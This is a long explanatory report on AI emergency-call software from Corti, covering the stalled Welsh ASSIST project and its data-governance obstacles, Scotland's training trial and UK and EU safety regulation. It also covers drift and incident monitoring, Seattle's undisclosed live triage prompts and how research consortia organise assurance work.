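Researchers had tested the detector in cities, but much of Wales is rural and ambulances often have far to travel. Survival falls by about 10 per cent with each minute's delay to defibrillation, so a patient in a remote village depends more on the caller's chest compressions, and therefore on a call-taker who recognises the arrest. False alerts may also do more harm there, because an ambulance sent out needlessly takes longer to return. An alert threshold that suits Copenhagen could be too high or too low for Wales.

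The detector also had to recognise the speech of callers in Wales. Corti had trained it on American and Australian English, Danish and Swedish, and was still testing it on British English. Corti acknowledged in *The NHS implements artificial intelligence to support emergency calls in Wales* that Welsh accents differ greatly from the speech it had used in the laboratory, and it planned to train the software on old local calls.

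Calls in Welsh posed a harder problem, because there are so few recordings of cardiac arrest calls in the language. About 60,000 people a year have a cardiac arrest outside hospital in the UK, which suggests roughly 2,700 in Wales. If one in twenty of the calls were in Welsh (an invented share), there would be about 130 a year. If engineers kept a whole year's calls for testing and the detector caught 85 per cent of the arrests, chance alone could move that result by about six points either way, and there would be no calls left for training. An overall score would also hide a failure in Welsh, because a detector that caught 85 per cent of arrests in English and none in Welsh would still score about 81 per cent.

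Speech software for Welsh remains a problem elsewhere in the health service. After a trial of AI note-taking in Cardiff, Nation.Cymru's *AI cuts time spent writing clinic letters by 70%* reported that researchers still had to find out how well the tool worked in Welsh.

### Why Corti could not simply have the recordings

The ambulance service already had the recordings, because it records and audits its emergency calls. *Information governance as a socio-technical process* (Rees, Holding and Sujan, 2023) describes what happened when the team tried to use them. Nobody from Corti is a co-author, so the paper mainly gives the ambulance service's account.

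The partners first assumed that Corti could work with anonymous data, and they wrote this into their agreements. In technical meetings, they learned that Corti also needed details such as the date, time, length and type of each call. The team concluded that it could not guarantee anonymity, given the number of recordings and their format. Even with names and addresses removed, a voice can reveal a person's age, sex and health, and where they come from.

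Asking for consent was no better, because the team decided that contacting people about what may have been the worst call of their lives could do psychological harm. In most cardiac-arrest calls, the team would also have had to ask two people, the caller and the patient, and the patient may have died.

The service also had to satisfy two separate bodies of law. UK data protection law (the UK GDPR) requires a lawful basis for using personal data and an additional one for health data. The common law duty of confidentiality covers what patients tell the people who treat them. Meeting one does not satisfy the other, and a breach of confidence also makes the use of the data unlawful under the UK GDPR.

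Health staff usually meet the duty of confidentiality through implied consent, meaning that patients expect the people treating them to see their information. Implied consent covers only a patient's direct care. Testing a detector on last year's calls does not contribute to those patients' care, so implied consent did not seem to apply.

An earlier case had shown the danger of stretching implied consent. The Royal Free hospital trust in London gave Google DeepMind 1.6 million patient records to test an app that helps clinicians find patients at risk of acute kidney disease, and DeepMind relied on implied consent to use them. Fiona Caldicott, the health department's senior adviser on data protection, objected that testing an app was not direct care and that patients should have been told. The trust replied that it could not have approved the app as safe without testing it on real patient information.

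Both had a point, and a service that follows both can get stuck. It needs patient data to show that software is safe, but it can't treat the software as part of care until it has shown this. Taken literally, the rule might even make it easier to justify running an untested detector on a live call, where an alert could help that patient, than testing it on old recordings first. Clinicians who spoke to the Welsh team, however, argued that the service had an ethical duty to use the calls because so few people survive a cardiac arrest.

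As a legal alternative to consent, the Confidentiality Advisory Group can recommend that the Health Research Authority or the Health Secretary set aside the duty of confidentiality for a particular purpose. It approved another Welsh study, described in EMRTS's *Algorithmic Assist*, of the staff who decide when to send specialist critical-care teams. However, that study involved much less access to confidential information. The researcher watched for more than 50 hours from too far away to read the screens, made no recordings and took notes on paper. The project then tested decision aids on simulated lists of calls. Researchers can learn a lot this way about how staff respond to software, but not whether the software understands callers from Gwynedd.

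### Eighteen months of talks

The service also had to write a data protection impact assessment, which sets out what an organisation will do with personal data and the risks involved. Its staff found they didn't know enough about the software to complete it. Corti had the information, but the partners had to agree on collaboration and confidentiality terms before they could discuss technical details.

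The team consulted the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and the body that runs digital services for the NHS in Wales. Both were willing to talk informally, but the only formal advice the team received was an acknowledgement that its case did not fit the existing guidance easily. Rees and colleagues describe people at many levels, inside and outside the service, who hesitated to make a binding decision. Their hesitation is understandable, since anyone who approved the transfer might have to defend it in public, as the Royal Free had to, and delaying carried no such risk. The talks lasted more than 18 months.

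The partners explain the delay differently. York's case study attributes it to the law, concluding that data protection rules and the Confidentiality Advisory Group's process are insufficient for putting such a system into practice. Rees and colleagues put more weight on interpretation and preparation. They want projects to start information governance work early, and organisations to learn enough about AI and safety assurance to negotiate properly. Their own account supports this, because a service that understood the software would have known at the start that the recordings could not be made anonymous, although it would still have had nobody willing to give formal advice.

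### Bringing the software to the data

Informal discussions with the regulators led to another plan. The ambulance service would install Corti's software on its own computers and let Corti's engineers work on it there, instead of sending recordings to Corti. Legally, the service would be the data controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and Corti would be the processor, which acts on the controller's instructions.

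This solved a privacy problem but created a safety one. Rees and colleagues warn that the arrangement could imply that whoever uses the software is responsible for assuring it, which would shift the burden from Corti to the ambulance service. Controlling the data doesn't give a service the knowledge to do this. Only Corti could explain how it had trained the model and what it had left out. Neither organisation had done this kind of safety assurance before, so they relied on outside specialists, who needed access to both organisations' data.

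Corti was also unsure whether a local copy, cut off from its development platform, was feasible. It had expected to put the calls through its usual process for adapting and testing the software. A separate Welsh version would need its own maintenance too. Whenever Corti improved its main product, someone would have to decide whether to add the change to the Welsh copy, and then retest it.

Local hosting could also have improved the evidence, because a service that holds the recordings can keep some back from the developers, run the tests itself and give Corti only the results. This requires staff who can design a fair test, which the Welsh service lacked. The partners could have used the contract to deal with the wider risk, making Corti responsible for evidence about how it built the model and the service responsible for evidence about its use in the control room. NHS clinical risk standards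 already distinguish between makers and users in this way.

### Scotland sent the audio

In April 2025 the Scottish Ambulance Service also began sharing recordings with Corti. According to its *Emergency Call Artificial Intelligence Pilot Trial*, the service sent encrypted copies of its emergency calls to a server, and Corti fed them into a language model already trained on more than 10 million such calls so that the model could learn how people in Scotland describe illness. Call-takers worked as usual, and the detector was not live. The plan was to stop after four months and delete the data.

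The Scottish service sought guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office and let callers opt out by emailing their phone number and the date and time of their call. An opt-out protects only people who know about it, and few callers would look for one after an emergency. Still, the service published what it was doing. By contrast, Beekman reported that Seattle's fire department ran Corti's software on live calls for more than two years without telling the public.

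The Scottish trial shows that a British service can share emergency calls, at least for training. But the two services faced different rules, because the Confidentiality Advisory Group covers only England and Wales, and the public notice doesn't describe how Scotland dealt with the duty of confidentiality. The trial therefore doesn't show that the Welsh team was too cautious.

Two of the privacy promises make the safety evidence harder to produce. Once the calls are deleted, nobody can check which ones the model learned from unless someone has kept a detailed description of them. The service also promised that nobody outside it would hear the calls. If it keeps that promise, only its own staff can check whether the software correctly transcribed a caller from Shetland. Part of the assurance work therefore falls to the deployer even when the data leave its premises.

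### What each IT job adds to the safety case

A table in *FUTURE-AI* (2023), an international guideline for AI in health care, has one line on IT managers, about promoting ways to deploy and monitor trustworthy and secure tools. For a detector in a control room, that would involve at least the following work.

| Work | What staff do | Safety evidence that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | Obtain calls lawfully and record where they came from | Test results, and the claim that the test calls represent the region's callers |
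| Hosting | Run the model on equipment that can handle the busiest hour | The claim that the installed model performs as well as it did in the laboratory |
| Links to the call-handling system | Send live audio to the model, and each alert to the right screen | Measurements of how soon the call-taker sees an alert |
| Version control | Record every change to the model, its threshold and its supporting software | Every test result, since each applies only to the version tested |
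| Uptime | Measure outages and show call-takers when the detector is off | The share of calls covered, and the claim that the service can cope without it |
| Security | Control and record who can reach the system, including the vendor's engineers | The claim that nobody has altered the model or the audio since the tests |
| Logs | Keep a record of what the model received, estimated and displayed | Investigations of missed arrests, and performance figures from live calls |

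The server capacity needed to analyse emergency calls is easy to underestimate. The Welsh Ambulance Service's *Public Accountability Meeting Evidence Paper* (2026) reports 542,000 emergency calls in a year, or about 62 an hour. If a call lasts eight minutes on average (an invented figure), about eight are in progress at any moment. If calls arrive at random, a server that can analyse 12 at once will still be over capacity about 8 per cent of the time. Real calls bunch together more than that, for instance on icy mornings, so the calls the server drops would be concentrated in the hours when call-takers are busiest. An undersized server was one reason the Copenhagen trial lost a quarter of its calls.

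A high uptime target can still leave many patients without cover. A detector that is running 99 per cent of the time would miss about 5,400 Welsh calls a year, including roughly 27 cardiac arrests.

A model tested on archived recordings could do better or worse on live calls, even with the same callers, because of how it is linked to the telephone system. Recording systems may compress the sound or mix both speakers into one track, while the live line may carry each speaker separately. IT staff can easily check for a difference in results by passing test calls through the live route and comparing the transcripts with those from the archive.

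Version control matters because a vendor's update can make earlier test results out of date. Suppose a service finds in March that the detector flags 85 per cent of arrests, and in June the vendor installs a new speech model to improve performance in Danish. The March result no longer applies. The service can rerun a fixed set of old calls before it accepts each update, but only if it has permission to keep those calls. Staff may need to install security patches within hours, so the service also needs a short version of the test.

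Logs matter most after something has gone wrong. If a patient dies after a call in which the call-taker saw no alert, the audio may never have reached the model, the model may have transcribed the caller's words wrongly, its estimate may have stayed just below the threshold, or the alert may have appeared on a colleague's screen. Each fault needs a different repair, and without a record of the audio connection, the transcript, the model's estimates during the call and where any alert was displayed, investigators would have to guess which one occurred.

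Logs don't contain the patient's diagnosis, so counting the arrests the detector misses also requires hospital records or a cardiac-arrest registry. Matching those records to calls means using identifiable patient data again, so the legal questions that delayed ASSIST would return after launch. A service that settles the legal basis only for training data may be unable to monitor the finished system.

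### What happened in Wales

ASSIST did not lead to a working detector. According to York's case study, the Welsh service had "not yet" deployed the software. The Welsh Ambulance Service's *Research, Development & Innovation Department 2024 – 2025 Annual Report*, which covers 2023 to 2025, mentions ASSIST only as an earlier collaboration and lists no live use of the detector. Corti's headline that the NHS "implements" its AI in Wales described an intention. The company's announcement also credited the technology with Copenhagen's survival rate of about 20 per cent, although the trial there found no significant gain even in recognition.

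The safety case seems to have remained unfinished, at least in public. The University of York's *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)* reports that the team completed and analysed the interviews and used them to define the operating conditions and safety requirements for the control room, but only that work on the safety case "has started". Neither York's list of outputs nor the ambulance service's list of publications includes a finished safety case or the interview findings. Preston and colleagues count ASSIST among the completed demonstrators, but it seems complete only in the sense that the funded project ended.

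The team did publish a study protocol and an unusually frank account of the data problem. York also credits the project with starting a community of practice and influencing policy. Its case study claims that the project improved safety at the ambulance service, but gives no measurements. The delay probably did patients little harm, since any benefit in Copenhagen was slight. But the unpublished interviews are a loss, because other services considering such an alert could have learned from them.

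Since then the ambulance service has used other means to change how it handles calls. It introduced software that helps control-room clinicians assess callers by telephone (Welsh Ambulance Service, *New telephone triage support system is live for 999 calls*). In December 2024, paramedics and nurses began quickly reviewing most emergency calls (Welsh Ambulance Service, *Rapid clinical screening to improve outcomes for 999 callers*, 2024). The service has also joined York in a new centre that trains doctoral students in AI safety.

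In July 2025 the service created a separate "purple" category for cardiac and respiratory arrests. The Welsh Ambulance Service's *How Our Service is Changing* explains that fewer than 5 per cent of people survive a cardiac arrest outside hospital. The BBC's *Ambulance trial sees 814 calls in most urgent category* reports that resuscitation started within about four minutes in the first figures, which covered 814 calls. In Copenhagen, dispatchers began giving instructions after about two and a half minutes. The two services may not start the clock at the same point or count the same calls, but the gap suggests that a well-designed alert might help more in Wales than in Copenhagen.

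Anyone who revived the project would have to repeat much of the earlier work. Call-takers now use different call categories, and a clinician may review a call soon after it comes in, so the staff interviews no longer describe how the control room works. The recordings that the partners spent 18 months discussing are also out of date, and a new team would need permission to use more recent ones.

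## What must a service show before and after it goes live?

Two national standards require an ambulance service in England to complete a written safety case before running a detector like Corti's on live calls. The Welsh partners began one but did not finish it. Medical-device law adds duties for the developer, and the European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions emergency-call software. None of these rules sets the share of cardiac arrests that a detector must catch, so the people who apply them still have to make the hardest decisions.

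### The English standards for health software

DCB0129 applies to organisations that make health IT systems, and DCB0160 to organisations that deploy them. The current versions date from 2018, and NHS England has since put them under review. Each organisation must appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management. The officer oversees a plan, a hazard log (a running list of hazards, their causes and the measures against them) and a safety case report (the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable).

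The developer gives its report and hazard log to the buyer, which writes its own versions for the setting where staff will use the software. For a cardiac-arrest detector, the developer's log might contain "the speech model mishears a caller on a poor line". Only the ambulance service could add "a call-taker assumes a blank screen means no cardiac arrest", because it knows how its call-takers work.

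The guidance to the standards includes a grid that scores hazards from 1 (acceptable) to 5 (unacceptable), based on five levels of severity and five of likelihood that staff choose from. A single death is in the second-highest severity level, and scores 2 if its likelihood is "very low" and 5 if it is "very high". A service can accept a score of 2 when reducing the risk further would be impractical.

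The likelihood that the detector misses a cardiac arrest could be scored as very low or as certain, depending on whether a service counts per call or per year. On live calls in Copenhagen, the detector missed about 166 arrests in 169,049 calls, or one call in a thousand. The guidance defines its levels in words such as "possible", so a service has to decide for itself what to count. The grid also leaves out how many arrests the same call-takers would miss without a detector, which is probably the comparison that matters most to patients.

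The standards don't require anyone outside the two organisations to approve the result. The Clinical Safety Officer signs it off, and is usually an employee of the organisation that wants to go live. Approval therefore depends heavily on one person's independence, and on whether they understand the software well enough to question the developer's figures. In Wales, ambulance service staff found that they didn't know enough about the detector to fill in a data protection form.

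### Medical devices and the AI Airlock

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 treat software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. A cardiac-arrest detector probably qualifies. Software that suggests which callers could speak to a nurse is harder to classify, because it has to judge how ill the caller is but its maker might describe it as a tool for managing workload. Two products that analyse the same calls could face different rules because their makers describe them differently.

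The regulations sort devices into classes by risk. Makers of devices in the lowest class, which has included much standalone software, declare their own compliance. Higher classes require an audit by an independent approved body. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which enforces the regulations, has been planning for several years to move much of this software into the higher classes.

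In 2024 the MHRA opened the AI Airlock, a scheme in which its staff work with developers and the NHS on products that existing tests don't suit. The pilot included a chatbot that answers questions using clinical guidelines and a service from the company Newton's Tree that monitors other hospital AI for declining performance. The agency chose a second group of products in 2025. Taking part doesn't amount to approval. The regulator and developers use the scheme to find out what good evidence would look like, for instance on how to monitor a product after sale. The MHRA also set up a national commission in 2025 to recommend new rules for AI in health care.

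### Emergency calls in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists high-risk uses of AI, including evaluating and classifying emergency calls, dispatching police, firefighters or medical aid, setting priorities for dispatch, and triaging emergency patients. A cardiac-arrest alert and a nurse-line prompt both seem to fall within that wording.

These duties have not started, because the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including emergency calls, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside checks under other EU safety laws.

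Developers of listed systems will have to manage risks throughout a system's life, show that its data are relevant and sufficiently representative, keep technical documents, build in automatic logs, state its accuracy, and design it for human oversight. The Act names automation bias as something overseers must be able to guard against. Developers of emergency-call software assess their own compliance, and no outside inspector has to check it beforehand.

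As a deployer, a public ambulance service will have to assign oversight to staff with the training and authority to do it, monitor the system, and assess its effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it. It must also tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them. An announcement would take up time during an emergency call, so a service would probably do better to publicise the system beforehand. Someone whose health suffers because of a decision based largely on the system's output can ask the service to explain the system's part in it.

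A developer can keep its system out of the high-risk category by arguing that it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision. A vendor of advisory prompts might well argue this, since a person always makes the final decision. But a service can measure whether a prompt influences decisions by hiding it on some calls and comparing what call-takers do.

### Drift

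A system that met every requirement on its first day can get worse without being changed, because the incoming data drift away from the training data. For example, callers might begin describing a new illness that leaves people gasping, or the telephone company might compress sound differently. In England the deployer has to keep its hazard log and safety case up to date while the system is in use. The AI Act requires the developer to have a monitoring plan and the deployer to keep logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short for cardiac arrests if a registry takes longer to confirm which calls were real arrests.

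Drift is slow to detect even with good records. The Copenhagen software processed calls for about 70 cardiac arrests a month. If its true sensitivity were 85 per cent, chance alone could move the measured figure by more than eight points either way in one month, so a fall to 75 per cent might go unnoticed. Three months of calls would make the fall fairly clear, but by then the model would have missed about 20 arrests that it would previously have caught. For a group that makes up one caller in twenty, a ten-point fall could still be due to chance after a full year. A service therefore can't promise to notice quickly that the software has stopped working for a minority of callers, and has to test for that in advance with calls collected for the purpose.

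### Updates, incidents and withdrawal

Under the AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, but developers of systems that keep learning can avoid this for changes they specified and assessed at the start. Similarly, an ambulance service whose vendor sends frequent updates could agree in writing that the vendor may correct the spelling of drug names at any time, must rerun the fixed set of test calls before replacing the speech model, and needs a revised safety case before changing the alert threshold or adding a language. Without such an agreement, someone has to decide whether each update matters, often from the vendor's release note alone.

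The AI Act gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident once they establish a link with their system, or see that one is reasonably likely. If someone has died, they have 10 days. Great Britain tightened its reporting rules for makers of medical devices in June 2025. Staff and patients can also report problems with a device through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme.

These rules work best for failures that people can see. If an alert appears beside the wrong call, somebody will probably report it. But if the detector misses a cardiac arrest and the patient dies, the call looks like many others, because most people who have a cardiac arrest outside hospital die anyway. Nobody has reason to suspect the software unless the service routinely matches its calls with patient outcomes.

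A service must also be ready to withdraw the system. The AI Act requires deployers to suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health or safety, and DCB0160 covers decommissioning as well as deployment. A service can set the triggers for withdrawal before launch, such as sensitivity below 75 per cent over three months or the installation of an untested update. This is useful because managers who have publicly praised a system may later delay withdrawing it by waiting for more data.

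### Corti in Seattle

None of these rules applies to Seattle. Its fire department has used Corti's software longer than most emergency services have, and its experience shows what can happen when a system doesn't go through a city's review process.

Corti first listened to Seattle's calls to test whether it could detect cardiac arrest. In 2019 the department signed an agreement to share data, and a city technology officer reviewed the idea. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), a reprint of a Seattle Times article, reports that she knew of research on racial and gender bias in AI and worried about its effect on life-or-death decisions. She advised the department to plan how it would share details with the public. She also warned in her memo of bias by accent and disability, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026). Her recommendations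 apparently had almost no effect.

At first, the department used the software only to check finished calls. Staff can review only a small percentage of medical calls, but software can check many more to see whether dispatchers asked the right questions. This is comparatively safe because an error does not affect the caller whose call is being checked.

The move to live calls came through the nurse line, which the city launched in 2022. The Seattle Fire Department (2022) expected to transfer 8,000 to 10,000 calls a year to the line, and to steer people with minor problems towards self-treatment, urgent care or a video appointment. The nurses work for the parent company of American Medical Response, the city's ambulance contractor. Firehouse's *Seattle 9-1-1 Callers Sometimes Get Uber, Not Ambulance* reports that they can also order an ambulance or a ride-share car. In 2022 the department also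 exempted ambulances ordered by nurses from its time standards, so the contractor no longer risked penalties when they came late. Corti's live prompts began in December 2023.

Seattle Fire Department's *2023 Annual Report* has one line about an AI component added to the dispatch system to route calls more quickly, and Corti advertised its work in the city. But few callers read annual reports, and that line doesn't mention that software listens to them or that it can suggest not sending an ambulance straight away. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that the department confirmed this only in late May 2026, two months after the Seattle Times began asking.

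### The reviews that Seattle did carry out

A Seattle ordinance requires a review of technologies that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. The fire department's dispatch software went through this review. The Seattle City Auditor must check approved technologies every year, and its audit of the dispatch software found inaccuracies in the department's report on it. The Corti prompts, which analyse what callers say to the dispatchers who use that software, never went through the review, so they also missed the yearly checks. Seattle Information Technology's *Surveillance Technology Community Equity Impact Assessment and Policy Guidance Report* (2025) explains that one of these checks is a report to the City Council on whether the ordinance is meeting its equity goals.

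The city was more careful with lower-risk software. Its formal AI policy from 2023 called for a person to check AI-generated content. In early 2026 the new mayor, Katie Wilson, paused the rollout of an office chatbot to make sure it fitted her priorities, as KNKX's *Mayor Wilson pumps the brakes on Seattle AI chatbot adoption* (2026) reports. The prompts on emergency calls kept running while the chatbot, which mostly drafted documents and summarised meetings, was on hold.

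After the newspaper's investigation, the department promised to be open about its use of AI, and it did publish an assessment of its next Corti project. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers a trial of at least six months in which an app transcribes what ambulance crews and patients say to each other. Crews tell patients about the app, and patients can refuse it. Crews also keep their own notes, correct the transcript, and then check the medical details that a language model extracts from it before copying anything into the patient's record.

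Even this assessment has gaps. It is dated 31 August 2026, although the trial was due to begin that month. It states that crews are to tell patients that their information won't be stored outside the place that holds their official medical record, but also that Corti's cloud stores and processes the data until deletion. Its risk section covers errors, workload and energy use, but not whether the transcription works equally well for every accent, a concern raised in the 2019 memo. Still, there are two chances to correct a blood pressure reading that the app transcribes wrongly, whereas if a prompt wrongly directs a caller to the nurse line, the only chance of a correction depends on a dispatcher who is hearing the problem for the first time.

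### "The dispatcher decides"

At a council committee meeting in September 2026, the fire chief, Harold Scoggins, defended the system by saying that dispatchers can ignore its prompts. His assistant chief had earlier told Beekman that dispatchers who do so aren't penalised. Being able to ignore the prompts without penalty is a real safeguard. KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) reports that Scoggins also pointed out that the service has a limited number of vehicles and a rapidly rising number of calls. An ambulance that goes to someone with a sore throat isn't available for someone with a stroke, so transferring no one would also be dangerous.

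But a dispatcher can decide well only if she learns how her decisions turn out. When asked about long waits for nurse-ordered ambulances, Scoggins told the committee that the contractor tracks those calls. He said they are "now out of our system" because they count as less serious emergencies, according to Beekman's account of the meeting. So once a dispatcher accepts a prompt to transfer a call, the city stops collecting the information that could distinguish a mistaken transfer from a correct one.

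Transfers to the nurse line rose 32 per cent after the prompts began, which also suggests that the software influences dispatchers' decisions. Some of the rise may reflect growth in calls, because the figure is the number of transfers, not the share of callers transferred. But if the prompts caused most of the rise, dispatchers transferred many callers they would otherwise have kept, even though they had the final say.

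Scoggins said the prompts respond to the caller's words and to "the pace, the tone, the tenor". He may have been speaking loosely, since the Corti detector tested on Danish recordings worked from a transcript. If he was right, the 2019 warning is more serious. Someone may speak slowly because of a stroke, or because English is her third language, and some people stay calm when badly hurt. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Beekman that she had no idea how the department had accounted for the risk of biased treatment.

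### Calls for suspension

By November 2026, experts wanted Seattle to suspend the live prompts until it had completed a public evaluation. According to a NewsBreak summary written partly with AI tools, *AI now used on all Seattle 911 medical calls, experts urge review*, the mayor's office has promised a public update in early 2027 on the city's uses of AI.

Suspending the prompts would remove a risk that nobody has measured, at the cost of a benefit that nobody has measured either. It would not fix the nurse line, since Pamela Hogan's long wait for an ambulance came before the prompts existed. The ambulance contractor settled her estate's lawsuit in the summer of 2026. (An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), links the software to a wrongful-death suit. The entry is machine-written, and the link seems to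 be an error. Someone who counted harms from such databases would get this case wrong.)

Tracking the waits might help patients more than suspending the prompts, but the department can't order it alone. The contractor signed a new five-year contract in 2025, and Scoggins said it would have to agree to any change. Some other cities already track nurse-ordered ambulances and hold them to time standards. EMS1 reports that Matt Zavadsky, who used to manage the 911 system in Fort Worth, told the Seattle Times that industry experts stress strong local oversight of nurse lines. Cities have the most power to demand such terms before they sign, so they have good reason to write the safety case before the contract.

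### Which evidence carries over from Copenhagen?

Corti's best published evidence comes from its cardiac-arrest detector, and Seattle's prompts are for a different job.

| | Copenhagen | Seattle |
|---|---|---|
| What a prompt suggests | This may be a cardiac arrest, so send more help | This may be a minor problem, so a nurse could take the call |
| Result of following a wrong prompt | An ambulance makes an unnecessary trip | A patient who needs an ambulance may wait for hours |
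| Result if the software wrongly stays silent | The arrest may go unrecognised | An ambulance goes to someone who didn't need it |
| How to find out who was right | A national registry of cardiac arrests | Following up each transferred caller |
| Public evidence on patients or decisions | A study of recordings and a randomised trial | A count of transfers |

A wrong prompt led to too much care in Copenhagen but leads to too little in Seattle, so a different measure of accuracy matters. Obeying every false alert in Copenhagen would have added only 2.7 per cent to the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens. If 98 per cent of Seattle's prompts were right (an invented figure) and prompts led to 9,000 transfers a year, 180 people a year would at first get less help than they needed. Dispatchers will also reasonably stop questioning a prompt that is nearly always right, which can make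 it more dangerous than one that is usually wrong.

The sensitivity and specificity measured in Copenhagen therefore don't show how well Seattle's model will work, because it has a different target and its errors will fall on different calls. Seattle also can't rely on a registry to settle which of the model's answers were right. Doctors can confirm whether a heart stopped, but whether a caller was suitable for a nurse is partly a matter of opinion. The obvious way to train such a model is on dispatchers' past choices, but it would then learn their mistakes too, and would look accurate when tested against those choices.

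Evidence about speech recognition partly carries over from Danish to English. If Corti can transcribe frightened callers over a telephone in Danish, it can probably do so in English after training on local calls, which Seattle has supplied since 2019. This supports a claim only about the average performance of one component. It doesn't show how well Corti transcribes callers who have strong accents or speak through an interpreter.

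Dispatchers' behaviour doesn't seem to carry over between the two cities. Alerts made little difference to what dispatchers did in Copenhagen, while transfers rose in Seattle. Dispatchers may find advice to transfer a call easier to follow because a transfer ends the call, whereas a warning means more work during a hard one, but nobody has tested that explanation. The medical director, Michael Sayre, told a symposium in 2025 that "we have now validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to switch it on for more serious calls. The published figures show only that prompts can appear during live calls and that transfers increased afterwards.

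The design of the Danish trial carries over best. If the software hid its prompts on a random half of calls, the department could compare how patients in the two groups fared. That would go halfway towards the suspension critics want and would help the city learn whether the prompts benefit patients. The comparison has to include everyone for whom the software produced a prompt, shown or hidden, because the patients most at risk are those whom dispatchers transferred only because of the prompt.

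Even a simpler check would help. If the department followed up 3,000 transferred callers and found that none had come to serious harm, it could be fairly confident that the true rate of serious harm was below one in 1,000. At the volume it expected in 2022, reaching 3,000 transfers would take about four months, and the prompts have been running for almost three years.

The University of Washington is evaluating the programme, but officials gave the committee no details. The university and the city have already built a tool that links patient care records with dispatch data (UW Department of Emergency Medicine, *Data system gives EMS leaders real-time insight into 911 response*, 2026). But paramedics write those records, so a caller who went to the nurse line and never saw a paramedic probably doesn't have one. To find out what happened to such a caller, the evaluators will need the contractor's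 records, hospital and death records, or a phone call to the caller's home.

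## How do research consortia organise the work?

Safety work on learned systems often depends on several organisations. Seattle's evaluators, for example, can't finish their work without other organisations' records. In the Welsh study, Corti knew how it had trained its cardiac-arrest detector, the ambulance service knew how its call-takers worked, and the people who could write a safety case worked for neither organisation.

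Four projects show different ways to organise a research consortium. The University of York funded small projects that other organisations often led. A team of academics, most of them without project funding, inspected the Copenhagen detector. In Germany, Siemens led safe.trAIn, a research project on driverless trains. Britain's main provider of air traffic control is a partner in Project Bluebird, which tests software that could direct aircraft. Participants wrote most of the accounts of these projects, so the accounts are better evidence of how the groups worked than of whether they worked well.

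### Small projects at York

In 2016 a review for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity, identified gaps in the assurance and regulation of robots and other autonomous systems. The University of York responded with the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which began in January 2018. The Foundation gave £10 million and the university about £2 million (Kelly, 2018, *Introduction to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme*). York's staff did some of the research, but from the start they planned to pass much of the work to others through calls for demonstrator projects.

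A robotics laboratory in Bristol, Volvo's construction-equipment business in Sweden, an Italian manufacturing company and the safety consultancy Adelard led four of the first five projects. The fifth took place in an intensive care unit in Derby. York kept a list of 14 "critical barriers" to assurance, such as handover between machine and person, explanations, and how much risk to accept. Several later projects match items on the list, including one on how autonomous ships can stay within safe limits and another on what explanations self-driving cars should give.

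In Wales, the pairing began when Nigel Rees of the ambulance service approached the researcher. He told the University of York that the programme gave his service money and easier access to expertise in IT, engineering and human factors. A service that comes forward has a problem it wants to solve. But a service without a head of research who goes to conferences might never come forward, and may need help most.

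*The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, from the University of York, reports 26 demonstrators. Preston and colleagues reviewed 22 of them, including seven in health and social care and four on road vehicles. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review* reports an investment of over £5.5 million in all 26, an average of just over £200,000 each. That would pay for a small team for a year or two, so a project could hardly accommodate 18 months of talks about data.

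York presents its guidance as the product of this work. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Guidance* includes AMLAS, SACE and the Body of Knowledge, an online collection of advice and examples. But all six people who wrote the AMLAS handbook were on the programme's team in Kelly's 2018 list, so that method came from York's core group. The demonstrators seem to have been more useful for testing AMLAS than for developing it. The AI Clinician team applied part of it to sepsis software, and another health project questioned manufacturers about each of its stages.

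Testing a method this way improves only the parts that the projects exercise. Preston and colleagues found that many projects consulted stakeholders, for example through surveys of carers or a panel discussion on ships, but hardly any studied the wider work system. They count only the Welsh project, which may be slightly harsh, since their own table describes the medication project in Derby as a study of the clinical system rather than the technology. They now plan a human-centred framework to fit alongside AMLAS and SACE, but they published that plan after the programme had ended.

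The programme ran until 2023. York credits it with 169 peer-reviewed papers, contributions to 14 research, regulatory and standards publications, and training for more than 1,000 people. These figures measure activity, not whether any service became safer. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy has taken over the work, with £10 million according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*. York's demonstrator pages and Body of Knowledge are now archived, but the Centre's researchers have revised AMLAS and built it into a broader approach called the BIG argument.

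### An inspection of the Copenhagen detector

York's demonstrators mostly dealt with systems still in development, but the Copenhagen detector was already in routine use when a team inspected it. The team used Z-Inspection, a method for judging whether an AI system is trustworthy. About 30 people took part, including philosophers, lawyers, doctors, social scientists and engineers (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021, *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*).

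They measured the detector against guidelines that an expert group set up by the European Commission had published in 2019. These contain four principles, such as fairness and the prevention of harm, and seven requirements, such as transparency and human oversight. The guidelines are the same for every kind of AI, so the team had to work out what they meant for an emergency call. It planned six steps:

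1. Check the experts for conflicts of interest, choose the team and decide what the assessment covers.
2. Write scenarios of how the system is used, including who takes part in a call and what each person wants.
3. Let the experts describe any problems in their own words.
4. Split into four working groups (ethics, law and health care, health care, and machine learning), which separately match the problems to the principles and requirements.
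5. Merge the four lists at a consensus workshop.
6. Check claims against evidence, then make recommendations and monitor the system.

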